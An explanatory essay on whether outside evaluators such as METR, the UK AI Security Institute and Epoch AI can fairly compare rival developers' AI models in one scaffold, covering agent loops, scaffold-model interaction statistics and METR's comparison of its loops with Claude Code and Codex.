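# Is it fair to test rival developers' AI models with one scaffold and one elicitation protocol?

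## How outside evaluators test many developers' models

AI companies publish test results for their own models, and a few outside organisations test the same models independently. Among the best known are the nonprofit METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Epoch AI. To compare competing developers' models, an evaluator picks a set of tasks and runs each model through software the evaluator has chosen, which supplies the instructions and tools and determines when an attempt ends. This software affects the score, so a model that does badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but work poorly with the software. The evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

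### From text generator to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the input into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a piece of text. The model produces more tokens, and software turns those back into text. The model cannot open a file or run a program itself, but it can write a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. A program outside the model can then carry out the request and send back the result.

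That outside program is the scaffold, the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools, runs its actions and determines when to stop. A model working inside a scaffold is an agent. Many people say "harness" instead of "scaffold", and usage varies enough that Hugging Face published a guide to the vocabulary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which is the scaffold, from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that assigns tasks, records every step and adds up the grades. Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together.

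### One task, from prompt to score

The most common scaffold is a ReAct loop, named after a paper on combining reasoning with acting. The model acts, sees the result and acts again. The UK AI Security Institute supplies such a loop with *Inspect*, its open-source framework for testing models, and the introduction to *Inspect* uses it on a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets access to an isolated Linux machine and must find and submit a short string, the flag, hidden somewhere on it. A run might go as follows, though the files here are made up.

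The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the evaluator's instructions (explore the system, find the flag) and some default wording. In the default wording, which the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* page gives in full, the model is told that it has several tools, that it should reason before it acts, and that it should call a tool named "submit" when it has an answer. The scaffold sends the prompt with a description of each tool, including bash, which runs commands on the Linux machine.

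The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in the current folder. The command doesn't run until the scaffold extracts it from the reply and executes it in the isolated environment. The scaffold then adds the command and its output to the record of the conversation and sends the model the whole record, including the original prompt. If the output is three file names, the model might next request the contents of one of them, notes.txt. The scaffold fetches the contents, adds them to the record, and the cycle repeats. Bolin gives an example from Codex in which a command prints a project's README file. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by the latest call and its result. Codex does not rely on OpenAI's server to remember earlier requests, so the model has access only to the earlier work that the scaffold sends back.

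Sometimes a model writes that it will run a command but doesn't include one. Some loops end the run when this happens. Inspect's loop sends a standard message telling the model to continue, or to submit if it has finished. A model that often makes this mistake would therefore fail tasks under some loops, when the same mistake would use up only one message under Inspect's.

When the model calls "submit" with a string, a scoring program checks whether the flag appears in it. In this example the model gets up to three attempts, though Inspect's default is one. A longer version of the exercise also stops the run after 30 messages.

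Other tasks need more elaborate grading. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome, which is the state the agent leaves behind. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Evaluators also repeat each task because a model's output varies between runs. METR launches six runs per task in its main test.

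### What the evaluator has to decide

Every step of that run depended on a decision that the evaluator made before the model produced a single token.

| Part of the setup | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Loop | Whether the model simply acts and looks, or also plans and compares several possible actions; what happens when it stops calling tools; how many submissions it gets |
| Tools | Which tools the model has, their names, and the form in which it must write its requests |
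| Prompt | The instructions, including any advice on how to work |
| Reasoning setting | How much reasoning the model does before it acts, where the developer offers a choice |
| Memory | Whether the model's earlier reasoning goes back to it at the next step ("retained reasoning"), and what happens when the record gets too long |
| Budget | The most tokens the model may read and write on one attempt (the token budget), and any limit on messages, time or cost |
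| Access | Which programming interface (API) connects the scaffold to the model, and which company's servers run the model |

The memory row matters on long tasks. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and a long run can fill it. Inspect's ReAct loop ends the run at that point unless the evaluator has chosen otherwise. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the record so far with a shorter one so that the model can continue. Two evaluators could therefore give the same model the same long task and get a finished attempt with one scaffold and an incomplete run with the other.

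Evaluators also make different choices on tests that don't need an agent. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four use the same questions but word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures (which control how random the choice of each token is) range from 0 to 1. Errors can also occur in how evaluators access a model. One company serving an open model did not receive the reasoning setting that Epoch AI had sent through an intermediary, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

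### Who tests, and what they measure

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced agents to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It takes no funding from AI companies, but METR does use substantial free tokens from them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and for those tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model on more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls off with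 length, the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

which equals one half when *t* = *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

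METR has published time horizons for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers. It chooses each model's scaffold using a small set of practice tasks before the scored runs. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report on public models, that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

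The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and its staff have worked on testing with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas covered in two years of this work: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of developers' safeguards, and influence on people.

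The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its Inspect framework to the public in May 2024 and uses it to run many of its own tests of leading models, according to AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. An Inspect test has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces an answer to each (either a single call to the model or a whole agent), and a scorer. The model's name is a separate setting, so an evaluator can write a test once and run it on models from more than 20 providers by changing a few words on the command line. That makes an identical setup for every model the easy choice, but Inspect does not require one. It can also run a scaffold built by the model's own developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI.

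Epoch AI has the widest coverage. Its *Included benchmarks* describes an index of general capability that draws on 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Many of the results come from outside leaderboards. Epoch AI runs other benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real reported faults in software. It runs these in Inspect with the same documented settings for every model. For example, each model gets an empty system prompt and its API's default temperature, so the temperature can differ between models.

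### Two reasons to test

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds and budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. None of these changes the model itself, but UK AI Security Institute researchers cite work in which the gains matched those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. A setup under-elicits a model when it leaves the model scoring below what it could achieve.

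How much elicitation a test needs depends on its purpose. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold, the same for every model, usually enough for comparing models. To find out what the best models can do, it thinks an evaluator has to use leading products like Claude Code. It is wary of adjusting the scaffold to each model, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting until the score goes up may end up measuring the adjustments.

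METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release to find out, among other things, whether the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR drew on test results, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Ranking the model against a rival in a common scaffold would not answer that kind of question.

When the ability is dangerous, either sort of error has consequences. A wrong order can mislead people who defend computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how many months the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber ability. If the scaffold happened to suit the closed models better, the gap would look longer than it is, and defenders would think they had more time to prepare than they do.

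A score that is too low can mislead even when only one model is being tested. Many developers have adopted policies that scale their safeguards to measured capability, an approach that METR helped to prototype. Under such a policy, a model that scores below a threshold may be released with weaker safeguards. If the evaluator's scaffold caused the low score, a skilled user with a better scaffold may later elicit the capability that the test missed. Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure, because a model that breaks into a test system without cheating has shown that it can, while a failure shows only that the model did not manage it in that setup. Some failures have nothing to do with ability. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, Epoch AI recorded 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, because it did not write its answers in the required format.

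The most a model can do also depends on who is using it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that criminals and hostile states differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. An elaborate system of cooperating agents may show what a well-funded group could get out of a model but overstate what a lone amateur could.

Evaluators often want both to rank models and to estimate how dangerous they are, and using one fixed setup takes the least effort when scoring many models at once. Developers, meanwhile, build scaffolds for their own models. Does giving every model the same scaffold and elicitation protocol treat rival models equally, or does it favour those whose training happened to prepare them for a similar setup?

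## What it means for a test setup to be neutral

Let *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*) be the percentage of tasks that model *m* completes in scaffold *h* (for "harness") with budget *b*. An evaluator who compares models A and B in one setup measures the gap between them:

gap(*h*, *b*) = *S*(A, *h*, *b*) − *S*(B, *h*, *b*)

Suppose a better scaffold raises every model's score by 10 points. The gap between any two models stays the same, and so does their order. A test setup changes the gap only if it affects the two scores by different amounts, and it changes the order only if that difference favors the lower-scoring model and is larger than the original gap.

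Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, separate these effects by splitting each score into five parts. At a fixed budget,

score = *μ* + *α*(*m*) + *β*(*h*) + *γ*(*m*, *h*) + *ε*

Here *μ* is the average over all models and scaffolds, *α* is how far a model's own average lies above or below it, and *β* is the same for a scaffold. The term *γ* is the scaffold–model interaction, the part of a scaffold's effect that differs from model to model. Variation between repeated runs makes up *ε*. Leaving that aside, the gap between two models in the same scaffold is

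gap(*h*) = [*α*(A) − *α*(B)] + [*γ*(A, *h*) − *γ*(B, *h*)]

The scaffold's average effect, *β*, has dropped out. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that such effects cancel only when the models share the same conditions. If an evaluator runs A in one scaffold and B in another, the gap also includes the difference between the scaffolds. The main argument for a standard scaffold is that it removes *β* from the comparison, although *γ* remains.

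Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. Averaged over four kinds of medical task, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, differences between scaffolds for 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. They add the scaffold and interaction shares and conclude that about a quarter of the variation depends on the scaffold. But only the interaction matters for ranking models in a shared scaffold, so the relevant share is 12%.

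The choice of setup is neutral between two models if the gap between their scores is the same in every setup. A weaker definition, which is enough for ranking the models, requires only that the same model score higher in every setup. Under either definition, neutrality depends on which setups, models and tasks are being compared, so no scaffold is neutral on its own.

### Two models in two scaffolds

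In this invented example, the evaluator tests both models in both scaffolds with the same budget.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Scaffold 2 | 62 | 70 | −8 |

Moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 adds 2 points to A's score and 20 to B's, so the ranking reverses, from A leading by 10 points to B leading by 8. The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 10 − (−8) = 18 points. Scaffold 2 also raises scores by 11 points on average, but that doesn't affect the order.

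Scaffold 2 may favour B, or scaffold 1 may hold B back. Across the two scaffolds, A leads by an average of 1 point, so relative to that average, scaffold 1 favours A by 9 points and scaffold 2 favours B by 9. If a third scaffold is added on which A scores 64 and B scores 72, B leads by an average of 2 points. Scaffold 1 now favours A by 12 points relative to the average, although its own results haven't changed. An evaluator who calls a scaffold biased therefore has to name the other scaffolds it is being compared with.

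Percentages add a complication because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. A scaffold that multiplies every model's odds of success by four would lift one model from 50% to 80%, but a stronger one only from 90% to 97%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 17 even though the scaffold had the same effect on both models' odds. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates this problem, which is well known in psychology, with memory experiments in which effects that add up in memory strength can look like an interaction in the percentage of items that people recall.

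*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that if the lines on a graph do not cross, some change of scale can remove the interaction, but if they do cross, no change of scale that preserves order can uncross them. The reversal in the example is a crossing, so it would remain after a switch from percentages to odds, while a gap that only narrows near 100% might not mean much. A constant gap near 0 or 100% does not show that a scaffold is neutral either, because the scores have little room to differ there.

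### How many tasks a reversal needs

The scores in the example come from a limited number of tasks, so some of the 18 points could be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When separate sets of tasks produce the scores, the squares of the standard errors add. With 100 tasks in each of the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is

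√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 100) ≈ 0.097

or 9.7 points. The interaction is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +37. Even this dramatic reversal would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. With 400 tasks in each cell the standard error halves, to 4.8 points.

Running the same tasks in every cell also helps. Some tasks are hard for every model, and this shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. If results in any two cells have a correlation of *ρ* and the cells have about equal variance, the variance of the interaction is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*. A value near 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the difference between two models' scores on the same questions usually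 has about the same variance as one model's score. Without correlation, the variance of the difference would be twice as large. The table applies *ρ* = 0.5 to the example.

| Tasks | Standard error of the interaction (18) | Of the gap in scaffold 1 (+10) | Of the gap in scaffold 2 (−8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cell, all different | 9.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 100, the same in every cell | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
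| 400 per cell, all different | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 400, the same in every cell | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The last two columns matter because an interaction can be real without changing which model leads. To establish a reversal, the evaluator needs good evidence both that A leads in scaffold 1 and that B leads in scaffold 2. With 100 shared tasks, the interaction is clear, at 2.6 standard errors from zero, but B's lead in scaffold 2 is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. With 400 tasks, shared or not, both leads are more than two standard errors from zero.

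Repeating each task also improves precision. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a comparison with separate questions and one answer per question needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Using the same questions and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

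Real tests of scaffolds are often smaller than the example. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, beat it in two and came last in the fourth. These changes in ranking may well be due to chance. Every pairing of model and scaffold was tested on the same tasks, but even if the pairings' scores across tasks had a correlation of one half, the standard error of an interaction between scores near 50% would be about 18 points, or nearly three tasks. The formula may also understate the error, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual standard errors are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred tasks.

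More tasks make the measurement of an interaction more precise, but they do not make the interaction go away. Hardy and colleagues express this as a formula for the reliability of a model ranking, which runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *I*/*k* + *E*/(*nk*))

*M* is the variance due to differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. *T* is the variance of the interaction between models and tasks, *I* is that of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining noise. In a test with *n* tasks and *k* scaffolds, adding tasks shrinks *T*/*n* and *E*/(*nk*) towards zero but doesn't change *I*/*k*, which only more scaffolds can reduce.

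On nine public agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of particular model–scaffold combinations, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Even an infinite supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had just two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how models and scaffolds interact are rough.

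### Does the test work alike for every developer's model?

Psychologists meet a similar problem when they give one test to people from different groups. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the condition as

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

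where *X* is the score, *ξ* the ability, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of scores. They argue that nobody can take it for granted between language models. The knowledge test MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer can raise a model's average by training it on legal questions without making it more intelligent in general. If each developer's models form a group, a scaffold violates the condition when two equally able models score differently because one of them had practised with similar tools. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes that researchers check AI tests for invariance across both models and deployment settings.

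Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for this kind of group difference in ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. They took models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and estimated how much success on each question depended on family after adjusting for the models' abilities. Then they rescored the models on the half of the questions where family mattered least. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had scored within one point of each other swapped places, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random halves of the same make-up. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

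These results concern the choice of questions, so they don't show how often a scaffold has the same effect. They suggest that a lead of less than a point is weak evidence even when the ranking as a whole is stable. The method estimates a model's ability from the same scores that it checks for bias, so it can't detect a scaffold that hurts one developer's models equally on every task. Those models would appear less able. Detecting such an effect requires changing the scaffold, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did with three scaffolds and five models.

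### Four meanings of fairness

People who call a comparison fair may mean that both models received identical inputs, that the evaluator put equal effort into eliciting each, that each ran in its best setup, or that each ran the way people use it in practice. With a few added assumptions, the example has a winner under each of these meanings.

| Meaning of fairness | Assumption | A | B | Winner |
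|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs | Both models run in scaffold 1 | 60 | 50 | A |
| Identical inputs | Both models run in scaffold 2 | 62 | 70 | B |
| Equal elicitation effort | Each model gets three days of work, and adapting scaffold 2 takes two days for A and five for B | 62 | 50 | A |
| Each model at its best setup | The evaluator has time to adapt scaffold 2 for both | 62 | 70 | B |
| Each model as it is really used | A quarter of each model's use is in scaffold 2 and the rest in scaffold 1 | 60.5 | 55 | A |

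Giving every model identical inputs is the easiest kind of neutrality to check. Anyone can rerun the test, and no developer can complain that the evaluator worked harder for a competitor. But the evaluator still has to choose the scaffold, and in the example, which model wins depends on that choice.

Effort is hard to define, so it is hard to make a test neutral by spending equal effort on each model. An evaluator could equalise days of staff time, money spent or the number of setups tried, and each could give a different result. Even with equal time, engineers who have worked with one developer's models for years will probably get more out of three days with its next model than out of three days with a newcomer's. In practice, effort is often unequal. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did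 lighter work on the others.

Comparing models under the setups where each scores highest comes closest to comparing what they can do. But an evaluator never knows whether a better setup exists, and keeping the highest of several noisy scores somewhat overstates a model's performance.

Customers care about how models perform in real use. Hardy and colleagues observe that a good fit between model and scaffold is part of what an evaluator should measure when someone is choosing a system to deploy, but a source of error when someone wants to rank the models alone. A ranking based on real use also depends on habits that can change. If a share *w* of each model's use is in scaffold 2, A's lead over B in the example is 10 − 18*w*, so B takes the lead once *w* passes 5/9, or about 56%, even if neither model improves.

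### Why one score is only a lower bound

Let *C*(*m*), the capability of model *m*, be the highest score it could reach with any scaffold and budget available to the people an evaluator is concerned about. The tested setup is one of those available, so the score *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*) is a lower bound on *C*(*m*).

This lower bound holds only if the model has not cheated or memorised the answers. It must also allow for sampling error, so 60 successes in 100 tasks support a lower bound of about 52% with 95% confidence. Finally, the test must not give the model help that its users would lack. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models in one condition where the scaffold told them whether each answer was correct and let them try up to 999 times. A score from that condition is a lower bound for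 users who can check answers in the same way, such as a hacker who can see whether an attack has worked, but it may be too high for users who can't.

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods in a shared scaffold, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. They add that making models comparable doesn't guarantee that the setup has fully elicited their capabilities. A lower bound can be far below a model's real capability. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

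Lower bounds become a problem when an evaluator subtracts one from another. Sampling error aside, scaffold 1 shows that *C*(A) is at least 60 and *C*(B) is at least 50, but either could be as high as 100. The difference *C*(A) − *C*(B) could be anything from −40 to +50, so A's measured lead of 10 points does not establish which model is more capable. Adding the results from scaffold 2 raises the lower bounds to 62 and 70, which narrows the range to between −38 and +30 but still leaves the sign unknown.

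To get further, the evaluator needs some limit on under-elicitation. Write *e*(*m*) for the distance between a model's capability and its score in the tested setup. Then

*C*(A) − *C*(B) = [*S*(A) − *S*(B)] + [*e*(A) − *e*(B)]

The measured gap equals the real one only if the setup under-elicits both models by the same amount. If the evaluator had good reason to think that neither *e*(A) nor *e*(B) was above 5 points, a measured lead of 10 would mean a real lead of between 5 and 15. Trying many other setups without improving the score might provide such a reason, but using the same scaffold for both models does not. If scaffold 2 is the best that anyone could build, then scaffold 1 under-elicits A by 2 points and B by 20, and A's measured lead of 10 is really a deficit of 8.

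When a developer's safeguards depend on a threshold, the models' scores matter as well as their ranking. If the threshold were 65, testing only in scaffold 1 would put both models below it, with A closer, even though B can score 70.

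## The agent loop, and METR's comparisons of scaffolds

To check whether a scaffold is neutral, an evaluator has to change it. The loop is an obvious part to vary, because it determines how often the scaffold calls the model and which replies it acts on. METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two loops, ReAct and Triframe. In February 2026 it compared them with the developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

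### Four loops, step by step

ReAct, the loop used in the capture-the-flag exercise described earlier, calls the model once per step and runs whatever action the model proposes. The model can correct a bad action only after receiving the result.

Triframe adds a round of deliberation before every action:

1. An advisor suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose a next action.
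3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare all the proposals.
4. The scaffold executes the proposal with the highest rating and discards the others.

The same model fills all these roles. In the exercise, one actor might propose opening notes.txt, another searching the whole disk for the word "flag", and a third submitting a guess. If the raters prefer the search, Triframe runs only the search, and the guess doesn't use up a submission. Triframe therefore suits a model that is better at judging actions than at choosing them on the first try. It helps less if the model proposes the same action every time, because the raters then have no alternatives to compare.

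The extra calls use tokens, and how many they use can depend on the developer's API. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to use an interface with no option to request several replies at once, so its scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used.

Codex is close to ReAct. It takes one action after another, but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the main agent can start subagents at any point to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Triframe makes the model deliberate before each action, while Claude Code lets the model decide when to do so. Codex and Claude Code have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have optimised their scaffolds for their own models,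 whereas METR has not specifically optimised ReAct or Triframe for any model family.

### A loop built for one model

METR did first build Triframe for one developer's model, OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI trained this model to reason at length before answering, and METR tested it shortly before its release in September 2024. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) summarises METR's findings.

METR had an early version of o1-preview for two weeks and o1-preview itself for only six days. In a basic scaffold, the model was poor at using tools and responding to feedback, and it scored below models that were already public. But it seemed better than those models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and giving advice. METR therefore adapted the scaffold to these strengths. In the new version, o1-preview advised other models, and the agent selected from several options at each step.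 This agent did about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in METR's baseline scaffold. These changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

This interaction between scaffold and model is large enough to affect a ranking. If METR had used the basic loop for every model, it would have ranked o1-preview below models that o1-preview could match in a different loop. But the models that o1-preview was advising contributed to the result, so it doesn't cleanly measure what o1-preview could do alone.

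METR also couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The adapted agent made non-trivial progress on two of seven AI research tasks. This was somewhat below the best public model's result, but problems with API speed made the comparison imprecise.

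In METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most models in Modular, a simple scaffold very similar to ReAct. As before, OpenAI's reasoning models, here o1-preview and its successor o1, had trouble with tools and feedback, so METR ran them in a slightly different scaffold. Only o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet received two to three engineer-weeks of tuning.

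Models might also need different loops because they fail in different ways. In the same study, Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures and o1 in 2, but o1 gave up too early in 16 and GPT-4 in 8. A loop that blocked repeated commands would probably have helped GPT-4 more, and one that prompted the model to reconsider early submissions would probably have helped o1 more. The two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable, since o1 could do more of the tasks and so failed on harder ones.

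The time-horizon study included RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. One problem tests elicitation itself, because the agent has to write prompts and a scaffold that make GPT-3.5 as good as possible at programming competitions. Kwa and colleagues note that running several attempts and keeping the best can substantially improve scores on some tasks. Triframe works similarly on a smaller scale, choosing between single actions instead of whole attempts. They also cite AIDE, a scaffold that explores many versions of a program, as an example of how much elicitation can improve performance on software development.

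### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

By 2026, people were telling METR they suspected that its general-purpose loops held models back, given how much work had gone into Claude Code and Codex. METR had already measured the time horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe. To check the suspicion, it measured Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 again in Codex.

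METR ran the developers' scaffolds inside Inspect, using existing wrappers that it modified to show the agent its remaining token budget and to retry API requests that timed out. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million in every scaffold.

After the runs, METR looked for tasks on which a developer's scaffold had done much worse than METR's own, and read the transcripts for signs of technical faults. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. METR checked only tasks on which the developers' scaffolds had done badly, so any bias this introduced would have favoured those scaffolds. It also used a language model to scan all the runs for cheating, and reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

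METR compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons each time. If one scaffold has the longer time horizon in nearly every sample, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky tasks.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, since the usual standard would require one scaffold to win more than 97.5% of the samples. The percentages also don't measure how large a difference might be, so they fall short of showing that the scaffolds perform equally well.

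One possible explanation was that the developers' scaffolds need more tokens. METR plotted how each agent's time horizon grew with the number of tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not levelled off as clearly as METR would have liked. METR therefore repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and the preliminary result barely changed.

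The transcripts suggest other explanations. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report to a user who didn't exist, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck too closely to its plan. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it instead of going back. METR speculates that the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 several times used up most of its queries with an automated script that didn't print the results.

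METR thinks this is unsurprising, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work. Ending a turn with an offer to commit changes is reasonable when a programmer is there to answer. In METR's tests nobody answers, so a model that stops to report loses any remaining budget.

METR acknowledges that its wrappers were still rough, and expects that minor changes, such as a prompt encouraging the agent not to give up early, could improve results moderately. To allow a more direct comparison with Triframe, it tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might be much better at using Codex. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. Because of a scoring problem, both agents ran without the messages about remaining tokens on one of the 69 task families in HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks.

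The result agrees with METR's earlier, less formal checks. METR tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvements. It concludes that the choice between its scaffolds and the developers' probably doesn't make a huge difference for other recent models either. The evidence supports that conclusion for long software tasks that a model does alone, but doesn't show that the developers' scaffolds add little when a person is working with the model.

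### One loop for both models

METR's main results do not include both models in the same scaffold. They show that each model does about as well in the loop METR chose for it as in its developer's scaffold, but not whether a single loop would have favored either model. In a footnote, METR mentions preliminary measurements of the missing combinations, Opus 4.5 in Triframe and GPT-5 in ReAct. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct, and GPT-5 with Triframe.

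| | ReAct | Triframe | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Main measurement | Preliminary, seems worse than ReAct | Claude Code, ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of samples |
| GPT-5 | Preliminary, seems worse than Triframe | Main measurement | Codex, ahead of Triframe in 14.5% of samples |

For the question of fairness, the footnote matters more than the main result. Moving both models from Triframe to ReAct changes the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by

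[*S*(Opus 4.5, ReAct) − *S*(Opus 4.5, Triframe)] + [*S*(GPT-5, Triframe) − *S*(GPT-5, ReAct)]

If METR's impression is right, both brackets are positive, so the interaction is positive whatever the sizes of the two effects. Neither loop is then neutral between the models. Using ReAct for both would favour Opus 4.5, compared with using Triframe for both.

METR gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers can't calculate from the footnote whether the order of the models would have changed. Suppose one model does best in ReAct and another in Triframe, and each has a time horizon of two hours in its better loop and an hour and a half in the other. If the evaluator ran both in ReAct, the first model's horizon would appear a third longer than the second's. In Triframe, the second model would have the same advantage. Either test would use identical inputs for both models,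 yet would show a difference between two models that are equal at their best.

METR avoided this problem by using practice tasks to choose the loop that seemed to suit each model. As a result, the inputs differ. GPT-5 had a loop with a deliberation step before every action and twice as many tokens, so the difference between the published horizons includes the effect of those choices. Someone who defines fairness as identical inputs could object to both differences, though someone who wants to compare the models at their best would probably object more to a common loop.

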